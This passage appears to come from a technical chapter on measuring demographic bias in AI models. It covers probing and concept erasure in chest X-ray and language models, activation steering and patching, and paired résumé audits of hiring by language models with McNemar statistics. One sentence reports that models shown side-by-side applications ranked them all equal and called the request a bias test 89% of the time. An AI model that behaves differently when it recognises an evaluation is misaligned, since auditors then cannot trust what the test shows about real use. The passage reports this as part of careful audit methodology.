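Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, examined that inference. They used the same two public collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, with about 43,000 patients each. The last layer but one of their main network produces 1,024 activations, which we can call *h*. The final layer turns them into a score for each disease by taking a weighted sum:

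score = w · h + c

To probe the network, the researchers froze everything up to *h* and replaced the final layer with one trained to predict race. On CheXpert, the new layer's AUC was 0.78 for identifying white patients, 0.80 for Asian patients and 0.78 for Black patients.

Then they ran the same probe on a network trained only on everyday photographs, and the AUCs were 0.77, 0.79 and 0.78. Even a network with random weights gave AUCs between 0.67 and 0.75. So the probe succeeded mostly because the X-rays themselves contain information about race, and almost any network passes some of it on.

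We also can't learn anything from the probe about *w*, the weights that produce the diagnosis. Suppose there are two activations, the disease score is a₁ + a₂, and race is encoded in a₁ − a₂. A probe with weights (1, −1) predicts race perfectly. But if we change the race information by adding 1 to a₁ and subtracting 1 from a₂, the disease score stays the same. The diagnosis doesn't depend on the race information, even though it uses the same two activations as the probe. Glocker and colleagues therefore call a successful probe necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses race.

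Glocker and colleagues tried three other approaches, one of which was to correct the test data. The network gave the all-clear to 23% of the Black patients in CheXpert who should not have received it, and 25% of those in MIMIC-CXR, against a target of 20%. When the researchers drew new test sets in which the racial groups were the same size and had similar ages and disease rates, the figures fell to 20% and 21%. Most of this gap had therefore come from the make-up of the test sets. A gap remained for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), which the CheXpert network detected in 72% of affected Black patients and 78% of affected white patients.

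They also trained a network to predict disease, race and sex together. If race were useful for diagnosis, this network should have diagnosed disease better than the original, but its accuracy was almost the same. They argue that this isn't because the original network already had the race information it needed, since race was much easier to read from the joint network, with an average AUC about 0.17 higher than the probe achieved on the original.

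Finally, Glocker and colleagues looked at the main axes along which the activations varied. In the joint network, disease and race mostly lay on different axes. But in the original network, Black and white patients' scores for pleural effusion were still distributed differently, even in the corrected test set. They found no strong evidence that the diagnoses relied on race, but warned that they could have missed a weak link.

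A model relies on race if changing only the race information inside it changes its output, and none of these approaches makes that change. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) comes closer by correlating how strongly a model encodes an attribute with how unfair its results are. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) probes models for X-rays, eye images and skin images, finds demographic information in all of them, and links it to fairness gaps. However, strong encoding and unfair results could also have a common cause, such as a disease that looks different in different groups.

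### From probing to removal

Researchers studying language models had already met this problem, for example in Ravichander and colleagues' experiment, where models encoded tense without needing it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) proposed testing for use more directly, by removing the property from the activations and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

Elazar and colleagues removed properties with iterative nullspace projection, which *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) had introduced. The tester trains a linear classifier to predict the property, deletes the component of the activations that the classifier uses, and repeats this with new classifiers until no linear classifier does better than guessing. Because deleting many directions can damage a model whatever they represent, Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of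 random directions for comparison. In the language model BERT, removing some grammatical properties badly hurt its ability to fill in missing words, while removing others did no harm. How accurately a probe could predict a property was a poor guide to how much removing it hurt BERT's performance.

*LEACE* (2023), by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, replaced the repeated training with a formula. If two groups have the same average activations, no linear classifier can predict the group better than a constant guess. LEACE therefore finds the smallest change to the activations, in mean squared distance, that makes the averages equal.

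Neither method is guaranteed to remove only the intended concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) showed in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe often uses features that merely correlate with the concept. Removing what the probe uses also removes those features.

The toy model with the junior women shows how misleading this can be. Its logit for Yes was a₁, the applicant's qualifications, so the model ignored gender. The average man in the examples was at (5, 0) and the average woman at (3.5, 2), which gave a "gender" direction of (−0.6, 0.8). If we delete the component along that direction, both averages move to (3.2, 2.4). The men's average logit was 1.5 higher before the deletion, and now the two are equal. Seniority caused the original gap, but a tester would naturally attribute it to gender.

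The edit has also done some harm, because the model now treats equally qualified men and women differently, which the original did not. A woman at (5, 2) is as well qualified as the average man, and before the edit both had a logit of 5. After the edit, her logit is 4.16 and his is 3.2.

### Four ways to edit activations

Testers now use several kinds of edit. We can compare them using the layer from the first section, where résumés that signal a Black applicant average (4, 5) and those that signal a white applicant average (2, 5). The difference between the group means is μ = (2, 0), and scaling it to length one gives u = (1, 0). If Lakisha Brown is at (4, 5) and the logit of Yes minus the logit of No is a₂ − a₁ − 1.8, then the logit difference is −0.8 for her, as before, and 1.2 for the average white applicant.

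**Steering** adds a multiple of the difference between the means:

h′ = h + αμ

With α = −1, Lakisha's point moves to (2, 5), her logit difference rises to 1.2, and the model's answer becomes Yes. This shows that the rest of the model responds to a push of this size in this direction, but not that the direction represents only race. With α = −5, her point would move to (−6, 5), far from any applicant's, and the model's answer there would be weak evidence of how it treats people. A careful tester reports α and also pushes the same distance in random directions to check that the race direction has a larger effect.

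**Erasure** deletes the component along the direction:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

The tester doesn't have to choose a step size, but this edit treats zero as neutral, which it may not be. Lakisha and the average white applicant both move to (0, 5) and get a logit difference of 3.2. This closes the gap between them but also makes the model much more likely to output Yes for everyone. If the answer changes, the model was responding to something along *u*. That might be race, a correlated feature, or the unrealistic input, since no real applicant has a zero there.

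**Affine editing** moves everyone to the midpoint *b* between the two groups' average positions along *u*:

h′ = h − (h · u − b)u

Here b = 3, so both applicants move to (3, 5) and get 0.2, which is also the average of their original logit differences. Karvonen and Marks (2025) used this kind of edit on hiring models because it disturbs the model less than setting the component to zero. A changed answer is therefore better evidence that the applicant's position between the groups mattered. But the edit has the same weakness as erasure if the direction is wrong. In the toy model with the junior women, it would still put the equally qualified woman 0.96 ahead of the man.

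**Activation patching** doesn't need a direction at all. The tester runs the model on two matched résumés, one for "Lakisha" and one for "Emily", and copies the activations at one layer and one token from Emily's run into Lakisha's:

h′(Lakisha) = h(Emily)

The pasted activations are ones the model really produces. If patching changes the answer, some of the name's effect passes through that point in the network. But a name can also signal social class or age, and patching transfers those signals along with race. The patch's location also matters, because the output depends only on the last token's activations in the last layer, so patching there always carries over Emily's answer.

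An unchanged answer also doesn't prove that the model ignores race. If the tester erases race at one token, a later layer may recover it from the tokens of the name. Race may also survive in a form that a linear edit doesn't remove. Suppose one group's activation is always 0, while the other group's is −1 or 1 equally often. Both groups average 0, so an edit that erases the difference between their averages changes nothing, but the distance from 0 still identifies the group perfectly.

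### Erasing race from chest X-ray models

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Kim and colleagues who introduced TCAV, applied erasure to medical imaging in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. They used 230,697 X-rays from one Boston hospital, 24 patient attributes and six image models not trained on any of these X-rays. For each attribute, they removed the part of the activations that a linear regression could predict from that attribute. Then they trained a simple classifier on the rest and measured how much worse it was at detecting ten findings, such as fluid in the lungs.

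| Attribute | AUC of a probe for it | Loss in diagnostic AUC after erasing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was harder for a probe to read than race, but erasing it reduced the model's performance twelve times as much. The size of the drop depended mainly on how strongly an attribute was associated with the findings, and how easily a probe could read the attribute was a much weaker predictor.

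This is good evidence that the classifiers didn't need linear information about race, but weaker evidence that they didn't use it, because the researchers retrained the classifier after each erasure. A classifier that had relied on race could have switched to a correlated feature and done just as well. The researchers also measured the effect of erasure by accuracy, which might not fall at all if a classifier had used race in a way that made its diagnoses worse for some patients.

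A small neural network could still read race from the edited activations, with an AUC of 0.91. Kim and colleagues therefore tried, on five of the attributes, a form of erasure that also targets non-linear information. Heart failure and age still mattered most, and sex and race least.

Erasing race barely changed the differences in performance between racial groups. The gap between the highest and lowest AUC among four groups went from 0.071 to 0.070. When the researchers also erased heart failure and atrial fibrillation, the gap widened to 0.079. Part of this gap is probably noise, since some groups were small and the groups' AUCs were nearly equal when averaged over all findings. But a tester who saw the gap and a successful probe for race could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the model's use of race caused the gap.

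### Gender in CLIP's attention heads

A tester can also remove part of the network instead of a direction. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) did this with CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The version they studied has 384 attention heads, components that combine information from different parts of a picture. They asked it to name the occupation of people in 25,416 photographs. It labelled 78% of female doctors and 39% of male doctors as nurses.

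They looked for heads whose output matched words for gender more closely than words for the occupation, and chose four. Then they replaced each head's output with its average over all the photographs, so it no longer varied between them. Their measure of gender bias, Cramér's V, runs from 0 (no association between predictions and gender) to 1 (a complete association). It fell from 0.381 to 0.362. Removing four random heads from the same layers left it at 0.381 on average.

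The comparison slightly favours the chosen heads because Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 combinations of selection thresholds and kept the one with the lowest bias, whereas the control was the average of ten random draws. But the drop in bias was more than nine times the standard deviation of those draws, so choosing the best combination is unlikely to explain it alone.

The four heads therefore carry information that affects the predictions, and the effect was large for doctors. The share of female doctors whom the model called nurses fell to 55%, mostly because of a single head. But about 95% of the measured bias over all occupations remained. Some of it may pass through other heads, and some may not be reliance on gender, since photographs of men and women in the same occupation can differ in clothing, setting and equipment.

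Removing the heads also lowered accuracy on pictures of nurses by 5.4 percentage points, because the model classified more of them as doctors. For age, the same method found three heads, and removing them lowered the bias only from 0.224 to 0.222. Either CLIP spreads information about age more widely, or the method is worse at finding it.

### Race subspaces in Gemma

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, looked for race in two small language models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. They gave each model a short profile of a university applicant, with a name, a grade average and counts of clubs and recommendation letters, and asked for a Yes or No. Gemma admitted 62% of applicants with white names and 50% of those with Black names. (They had chosen prompts that produced a difference, so these rates aren't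 typical of the model.)

A single direction may be too narrow for something as varied as race, so they searched for a *subspace*, a set of many directions. They patched only the part of the activations that lay inside it:

h′ = P⊥ h(target) + P h(source)

P keeps the component inside the subspace, and P⊥ keeps the rest. The source is another applicant, whose qualifications may differ from the target's. Nguyen and Tan trained the subspace so that this patch would change the answer in the same way as replacing the target's name with the source's. In Gemma, the best subspace had 500 of the layer's 2,048 dimensions. On new pairs of applicants, the patch gave the same answer as the name replacement up to 85% of the time in Gemma and up to 72% in LLaMA.

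This is stronger evidence that the model uses race than a probe can give, because the researchers showed that the internal edit changed the text. But it doesn't show that the subspace encodes only race, since the search could use any 500 dimensions that reproduced the effect of the name.

They then replaced every applicant's component in the subspace with the average over all races. To measure bias, they compared the model's decisions on the same qualifications under names from four racial groups. The bias score is 0 if the decisions always agree and 50 if two groups always get a Yes and the other two always get a No. Averaging lowered the score from 13.5 to 5.8. Admissions rose to 63% for Black applicants and fell to 58% for white applicants, which reversed the gap and made it smaller. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised the score to 19.6.

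A model can also get a low bias score because it is broken. When Nguyen and Tan deleted 500 random dimensions, Gemma rejected everyone, so its bias score was 0. The same happened in a hiring task when they deleted the race subspace they had found for that task. Any test of this kind has to report how often the model says Yes as well as how much the groups differ.

The subspace transferred poorly, although the one from the admissions task worked on hiring, where averaging lowered the bias score from 7.3 to 2.7. When Nguyen and Tan presented the same admissions profiles as bulleted lists instead of sentences, averaging cut the admission rates from around 40% to between 1% and 5%. When the profile stated the applicant's race, averaging within the race subspace did barely better than averaging all of the layer's activations. Transfer was even worse in LLaMA.

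A tester can't find a race direction once and use it for every prompt. If editing that direction doesn't change the output on a new prompt, the model may be ignoring race, or the direction may not represent race in that prompt. A large change may only mean that the edit damaged the model.

### Pushing on single neurons

*Tracing the Latent Threads*, the study that compared explicit racial labels with cues such as language and country, also tested individual neurons. It asked three language models to guess patients' race from clinical-note sentences that contained only indirect cues. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian.

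The researchers picked neurons whose outputs pointed towards words for a racial group and forced their activations to be strongly negative. With a multiplier of 5, this corrected about 80% of Llama's most common errors, 75% of Mistral's and all of Qwen's. The Mistral and Qwen figures are based on only 16 and 27 errors. With only three possible answers, a random guess would also have been right half the time once the intervention had ruled out the wrong label.

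The results depended heavily on the size of the push. With a multiplier of 20, Qwen gave no usable answer in 63% of cases. A tester who tried only that setting might have concluded that the neurons were essential to the model's reasoning about race, when the push had simply disrupted the model.

High activity was a poor guide to influence. In Llama, the "Asian" neurons associated with indirect cues were more active than those associated with explicit labels, but changing their activity had less effect on the model's answer. The researchers suggest that other parts of the network partly compensated. The task was to name the patient's race, so the results don't show that the same neurons would affect a diagnosis or a hiring decision.

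### When more information about race means less bias

Erasing information about race makes sense as a remedy if that information causes the bias. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found a case where a lack of that information seems to cause it. They asked Llama 3 models to pair the words "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet", and counted how often the model gave "black" the negative word. An unbiased model would do so half the time. The 70-billion-parameter base model did so 64% of the time, and the version trained further to be helpful and safe did so 91% of the time, although that version was much less likely to agree with openly racist statements.

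Sun and colleagues suspected that the safer version represented "black" and "white" as colours, so the words did not trigger its training against racism. They tested this on the smaller 8-billion-parameter model by patching, which meant copying its activations for the two words into a question about whether a masked word referred to race or colour. The answer shifted towards colour. When they instead copied activations for names such as "DeShawn" and "Jake", it shifted towards race.

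The researchers then took activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them into the model during the word-pairing task. The share of biased pairings fell from 97% to 71%. The edit worked best in the early layers and did little in the later ones. Training the model to treat the words as racial lowered the share further, to 42%.

This internal effect is clear and runs against the usual expectation, but it is less certain how far it shows a reduction in *racial* bias. If the model was treating "black" as a colour, the edit changed the meaning of the question as well as the answer. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever a reader could plausibly take it to be about race. The words are also unusually ambiguous, so the result may not apply to a résumé with a name on it.

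Parikh and colleagues give a more general reason for caution about removal. In the warehouse example, 60% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants have the required forklift licence. If we remove *all* information about gender from the activations, the model has to say Yes equally often to men and women. Suppose it says Yes to 45% of each. Even in the best case, it will accept every woman with a licence but make two kinds of error that the original model didn't, rejecting a quarter of the men with a licence and accepting some women without one.

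They tested this on seven prediction tasks. To widen the difference between the groups, they first discarded half of the positive cases from the group that had fewer. In Dutch census data, removal lowered the probe's AUC from 0.77 to 0.52, which is close to chance. The gap between the groups' rates of positive decisions fell from 0.30 to 0.01. But the gap in error rates rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and the AUC for the prediction task fell from 0.90 to 0.71.

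A milder kind of removal makes the groups' activations alike only among people with the same true outcome, such as licence holders. It leaves a gap in decision rates between groups whose true outcome rates differ. On the Dutch data, this method kept the AUC at 0.89 and lowered the gap in error rates to 0.03.

In the two chest X-ray tasks, however, full removal of information about sex roughly halved the gap in error rates and lowered AUC by only 0.01, although probes could still recover some of the information. But it also widened the gap between men and women in how reliable the model's positive predictions were. Whether removal helps therefore depends on how much the true rates differ between groups, how complete the removal is, and which kind of fairness one measures.

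## How does a paired audit measure discrimination?

A paired audit changes the application instead of the model's activations, so auditors don't have to find a direction in the activations or risk damaging the model by editing them. Researchers developed the design to test employers, whose reasoning they couldn't inspect.

### From testers to fictitious résumés

In early audits of American employers, researchers sent pairs of people to interview for the same job. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) describes how researchers matched a white tester with a Black or Hispanic one on height, weight, age, dialect, dress and hairstyle, then trained them for several days. On average, the minority testers got fewer second interviews and fewer offers. But the two testers in a pair still differed in some ways, even after training. They also knew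 what the study was about, so they might have behaved in ways that produced the result they expected. Because using human testers was expensive, a study could afford only a few pairs, and one badly matched pair could determine the whole result.

In 2001 and 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago, usually with four fictitious résumés each, two stronger and two weaker. At each level of quality, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. Résumés with white names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, and those with Black names 6.45% of the time. The gap of 3.2 percentage points was about as large as the effect of eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate by 2.3 points for white names but by only 0.5 points for Black names, an increase that could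 have been due to chance.

Kline, Rose and Walters ran a much larger audit for *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They sent 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies, with up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. They planned to send each job four pairs of applications, with one Black name and one white name in each pair. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the white-named applicants and 23.0% of the Black-named ones, a gap of 2.1 points after adjusting for other features of the applications.

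### What randomisation and matching contribute

An employer who received the same résumé under two names would probably notice, so the four résumés Bertrand and Mullainathan sent to each employer differed in more than the name. An employer might therefore have preferred Emily's résumé on its merits. Assigning the names at random solves this problem over many applications. Each résumé is as likely to carry a white name as a Black one, so its merits help neither group on average. Chance still leaves small differences between the groups. In Kline and colleagues' experiment, 48.5% of Black-named applicants and 47.6% of white-named ones had an associate degree, but the degree had no detectable effect on contact rates.

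Matching removes differences between jobs from the comparison. Some employers contact nearly every applicant and others contact none, so if the two sets of names went to different jobs, chance differences between those jobs would add noise to the measured racial gap. An example in *power pairedproportions*, an entry in the manual for the statistics program Stata, shows how much matching can help. With 100 pairs and true rates of 53% and 43%, a study has a 35% chance of detecting the difference if outcomes within a pair have a correlation of 0.2, and an 87% chance if the correlation is 0.8.

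Poor matching can also create an effect that isn't there. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found one in their own data when testing whether rewording the instructions changed how five language models rated job applicants. The reworded prompts seemed to lower the ratings of Black-named applicants by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But the Black and white names in that part of the study were on different applications, and the difference was only 0.01 points when the applications were the same.

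An auditor can give a model the same résumé twice, first with Lakisha Brown's name and then, in a new session, with Emily's. The model has no memory of the first résumé, and every other word is identical, so the auditor doesn't need random assignment to make the two versions comparable. The auditor should still vary the résumés and names, or the result will apply only to that résumé and those two names. Unlike Bertrand and Mullainathan, who recorded real employers' callbacks, the auditor sees only the model's answers to the auditor's own prompt, and the company may use the model differently.

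Showing a model both versions at once works less well. Vohra and Ravikiran presented the same application side by side under four names, one for each of four racial groups, and allowed ties. The models ranked all four equal every time, and also did so when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked an open question about the request's purpose, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. So we can't infer from a tie in this format how a model would treat the same applicants one at a time.

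### Counting the pairs that disagree

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted Kline and colleagues' design to fourteen language models. (They are not the Gao and colleagues who built BiasLens.) They made four pairs of fictitious candidates for each of 6,006 real entry-level job postings, or 24,024 pairs in total. The candidates in a pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, and differed only in first and last name. The researchers prompted each model to act as an HR hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone screen.

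GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered yes for 91% of the candidates. Its decisions on the pairs fall into four groups. The counts of pairs in which both candidates got the same answer are approximate because they are calculated from the rounded 91% figure.

| | Black-coded name: yes | Black-coded name: no |
|---|---|---|
| **White-coded name: yes** | *a* ≈ 21,200 | *b* = 953 |
| **White-coded name: no** | *c* = 443 | *d* ≈ 1,500 |

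With n = 24,024 pairs, the callback rate is (a + b)/n for white-coded names and (a + c)/n for Black-coded names. The gap is the difference:

(a + b)/n − (a + c)/n = (b − c)/n = (953 − 443)/24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

Pairs in which both candidates got a yes cancel out in the numerator, and pairs in which both got a no add nothing to it. Only the 1,396 discordant pairs show which group the model favoured. A concordant pair may come from a model that ignores race, or from one that favours Emily but gives both candidates a yes. The name swap in the first section would count as a concordant pair because the answer stayed at No, even though the logit difference moved.

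McNemar's test checks whether the discordant pairs lean one way by more than chance would explain. If the model had no tendency to favour either group, each discordant pair would be like a fair coin toss. Out of 1,396 tosses we would expect 698 to favour the white-coded name, with a standard deviation of √1,396 / 2 ≈ 18.7. The actual count was 953, which is 13.7 standard deviations too high. McNemar's statistic is the square of that number:

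χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 510² / 1,396 ≈ 186

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Gao and colleagues subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, a small correction for approximating whole-number counts with a smooth curve. The result still rounds to 186.

The statistic measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. If the same 953 and 443 pairs had come from an audit ten times as large, the statistic would still be 186, but the gap would be 0.21 points. Concordant pairs therefore affect the size of the gap but not its direction.

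A gap in percentage points can also mislead if the callback rate isn't reported with it. Gao and colleagues say that GPT-3.5-turbo reproduces the gap from field experiments, which is true in percentage points. (They give Kline and colleagues' gap as 1.6 points, but the published figure is 2.1.) In relative terms, white names raised an applicant's chance of a callback by 50% in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment and by 9% in Kline and colleagues', but by only about 2% with GPT-3.5-turbo, because the model accepted almost everyone. The relative gap is larger for rejections, since the model rejected about 10% of the Black-coded candidates and 8% of the white-coded ones.

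### Why the job posting is the unit

The coin-toss argument holds only if the pairs are independent, but each posting supplied four of them. If something about a posting, perhaps the job title, makes the model favour white-coded names, all four of its pairs may show that preference, and they contain less information than four pairs from different postings would. In the worst case, the four pairs always agree, so the audit effectively has 6,006 observations and the margin of error is twice what the simple formula gives.

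Gao and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. They averaged the differences within each posting and treated each average as a single observation. They also used a bootstrap, drawing 6,006 postings at random from their list, allowing repeats, and recalculating the gap, 2,000 times over. The middle 95% of the recalculated gaps ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points. The formula for independent pairs gives the same interval to two decimal places, so clustering hardly mattered here, which isn't surprising because each pair had a new profile and new names.

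They did not cluster by name, although the same names appeared under many postings. If a model responds unusually to one name, all the pairs with that name share the error, and adding postings won't remove it. For this reason, Vohra and Ravikiran's statistical model included a separate term for each combination of first and last name.

### How many pairs does an audit need?

The answer depends on the gap *G* that the auditor wants to detect and on *D*, the share of pairs that are discordant. To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the auditor needs roughly

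n = [(1.96√D + 0.84√(D − G²)) / G]²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. In Gao and colleagues' data, *D* was about 6% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 15% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. For those two values the formula gives:

| Gap to detect | Pairs needed if 6% are discordant | Pairs needed if 15% are discordant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,200 | 2,900 |
| 1 point | 4,700 | 11,800 |
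| 0.5 points | 18,800 | 47,100 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. More discordant pairs also make a given gap harder to find, because most of them cancel out and add noise. An auditor doesn't know *D* in advance but can estimate it from a small pilot, which is much cheaper with a model than with employers.

Pairing reduces the number of candidates an audit needs. Detecting GPT-3.5-turbo's gap takes about 1,000 pairs, compared with about 2,800 people in each of two separate groups. Even so, *Bias in the Tails* (2026) notes that audits of language models typically use small samples, which limits their power to detect effects that are subtle or differ between cases. A finding of "no significant difference" from 200 pairs is therefore only weak evidence that a model doesn't discriminate.

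### Fourteen models

The table shows seven of the study's fourteen models. A positive gap means the model favoured white-coded or male names, and a negative gap means it favoured Black-coded or female names. GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from 2023 in the study, and the only one that significantly favoured white-coded names.

| Model | Released | Yes to white-coded name only | Yes to Black-coded name only | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
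|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | −0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

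Nine of the thirteen models released from 2024 on significantly favoured Black-coded names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points. The other four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results, for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, are no longer significant after a correction for testing fourteen models.

Gao and colleagues also compared 48,048 pairs in thirteen of the models to test for gender gaps. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the other twelve models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no significant gap. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gender gap in the study but no significant race gap, so a model's result for one attribute does not reliably predict its result for another.

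Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first pushed models away from the prejudices in their data, then past neutral, and recently back towards neutral. OpenAI's models fit this pattern, with race gaps of +2.12, −0.61 and −0.14 in order of release (leaving out GPT-oss-120b, whose gap was also close to zero). But GLM-5.1, the newest model in the study, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black-coded names. The claim of a reversal also depends on a single older model. And an audit that records only decisions can't show what caused them.

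The study also reports that race and gender gaps are correlated across models, which would fit a common cause in training. Calculated from the published figures, the correlation is about 0.3 across the thirteen models with results for both, but it falls close to zero when GPT-3.5-turbo is excluded.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found that gaps in recent models tend to be small. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage, and compared the models' ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings across racial and gender groups. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction. For shortlisting, the gap was −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to +0.2.

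To check that the audit could detect bias, the auditors added known biases to the triage rankings. The audit measured an added difference of 0.50 places in the ranking as 0.48, and one of 0.10 as 0.08, though noise made an effect as small as 0.10 indistinguishable from zero. Such a check makes a null result much easier to interpret, but few audits include one.

### What Gao and colleagues' test leaves out

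Gao and colleagues recorded only one-word answers. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero so the model always gave its most probable answer. Suppose a model gives Emily a 45% chance of a yes and Lakisha a 15% chance. At temperature zero, both get a no and the pair is concordant. A company that runs the same model at a temperature of one would interview Emily three times as often as Lakisha.

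Vohra and Ravikiran switched off the hidden reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 models can do before answering, though employers may leave it on. In a small rerun with reasoning on, the slight ratings advantage for applicants with Black-sounding names shrank, but the rerun covered only two models and one kind of decision.

All the jobs were entry-level, chosen by words such as "assistant" and "coordinator" in their titles. The prompt gave only each job's company, title, location and date, so the model had no list of requirements to check the candidate against. The gap might be smaller or larger if an employer pasted in a full job description.

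The result also depends on which decision the audit tests, because a model can favour women when it decides whom to call and men when it suggests what to pay them. *Before a Human Reads the Name* asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés in male and female versions. GPT-4o-mini, which favoured women by 1.85 points in Gao and colleagues' callbacks, estimated on average $899 more for the men when it acted as a regular recruiter. The two versions also described the candidate in different words, such as "technical lead" and "people manager", which accounts for part of the difference. In a follow-up on 300 résumés with identical descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate for three of four models when they acted as a regular recruiter, but for only one when they acted as a senior HR expert.

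Temperature zero also doesn't guarantee the same answer every time, though Gao and colleagues assume it does. Vohra and Ravikiran warn about this, and *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring models, ran every résumé 20 times at temperature zero because the answers varied between calls. Some discordant pairs may therefore be due to chance rather than the name. Random flips should go both ways about equally often, so they don't create a gap, but they make a real one harder to detect. An auditor can measure them by submitting the same résumé twice under the same name and counting how often the decision changes.

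### Penalty or bonus?

If a model rates Emily above Lakisha, it may be marking Lakisha down, marking Emily up, or both, and comparing only the two names doesn't show which. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, added a control version of each résumé with "Name Redacted" in place of the name.

He tested eight public AI services, some in both a fast and a slower version, for a total of thirteen models. He used three résumés, one strong, one moderate and one weak for the job, and put each under eighteen names that signalled Black, Hispanic and white men and women. Each model rated every résumé under every name from 1 to 100, in a new chat each time.

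The control made the most difference for the fast version of Google's Gemini. On the weak résumé, it rated Black men 18.8 points below the control, white men 21.4 points below, and white women only 8.3 points below. A paired audit of Black and white men would show that white men scored slightly lower, but not that both groups scored far below the control. On the strong résumé, the fast version of Claude rated every group 3 to 6 points above the control, though the evidence was weak for most groups.

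The nameless version may not be neutral, because real applicants rarely write "Name Redacted" at the top of a résumé. The model might treat the phrase as a sign of a fair and careful process, or as something odd. The control therefore compares a name with a visible redaction, and the model might respond differently to a résumé with no name at all. The study is also small, with three names for each combination of race and gender and three ratings per name.

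An audit that finds no gap between names should also check that the model responds to qualifications. In Webster's tests, the fast version of Grok seemed fair because it gave nearly every name exactly the same rating as the control on the strong and moderate résumés. But it hardly distinguished between candidates when he gave the models résumés that didn't fit the job. For a human-resources post, Grok scored the HR manager's résumé at 92, a fraud-team manager's at 92 and a finance manager's at 89, while ChatGPT scored the same three at 83, 61 and 24.

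### When the average is zero

Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs for warehouse jobs and 1,000 for reception jobs. In the warehouse pairs, 60 favour the man and 20 favour the woman. In the reception pairs, 20 favour the man and 60 favour the woman. Across all 2,000 pairs, 80 favour each, so both the gap and McNemar's statistic are zero. Within each job, the gap is 4 points and the statistic is 40² / 80 = 20, far above the threshold of 3.84. The model relies on gender in both jobs, but the pooled result doesn't show this because the two gaps cancel out.

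Similarly, Kline and colleagues found that real employers were, on average, almost equally likely to contact male and female applicants, with a difference of only 0.02 percentage points. But the gap varied between companies, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. Apparel stores tended to favour women, while wholesalers of durable goods slightly favoured men.

Estimated gaps would vary between companies even if every company treated men and women alike, because each estimate contains some luck. Kline and colleagues therefore calculated how much variation luck alone should produce and subtracted it. As a check, they compared the companies' gaps in different waves of the experiment, since a company's real tendency carries over from one wave to the next and luck doesn't. This method gave a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so most of the variation was real.

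The racial gaps also varied between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points around the average of 2.1, but no company showed signs of favouring Black applicants. Kline and colleagues could identify 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants while keeping the expected share of false accusations to 5%. For gender they could identify only one, a clothing retailer that discriminated against men, although they were confident that some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

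The average effect of gender was zero, but this average hid a difference between racial groups. A female name raised the contact rate by 0.7 points for white applicants and lowered it by 0.7 points for Black applicants. Neither effect is very certain by itself, but the 1.4-point difference between them is statistically significant.

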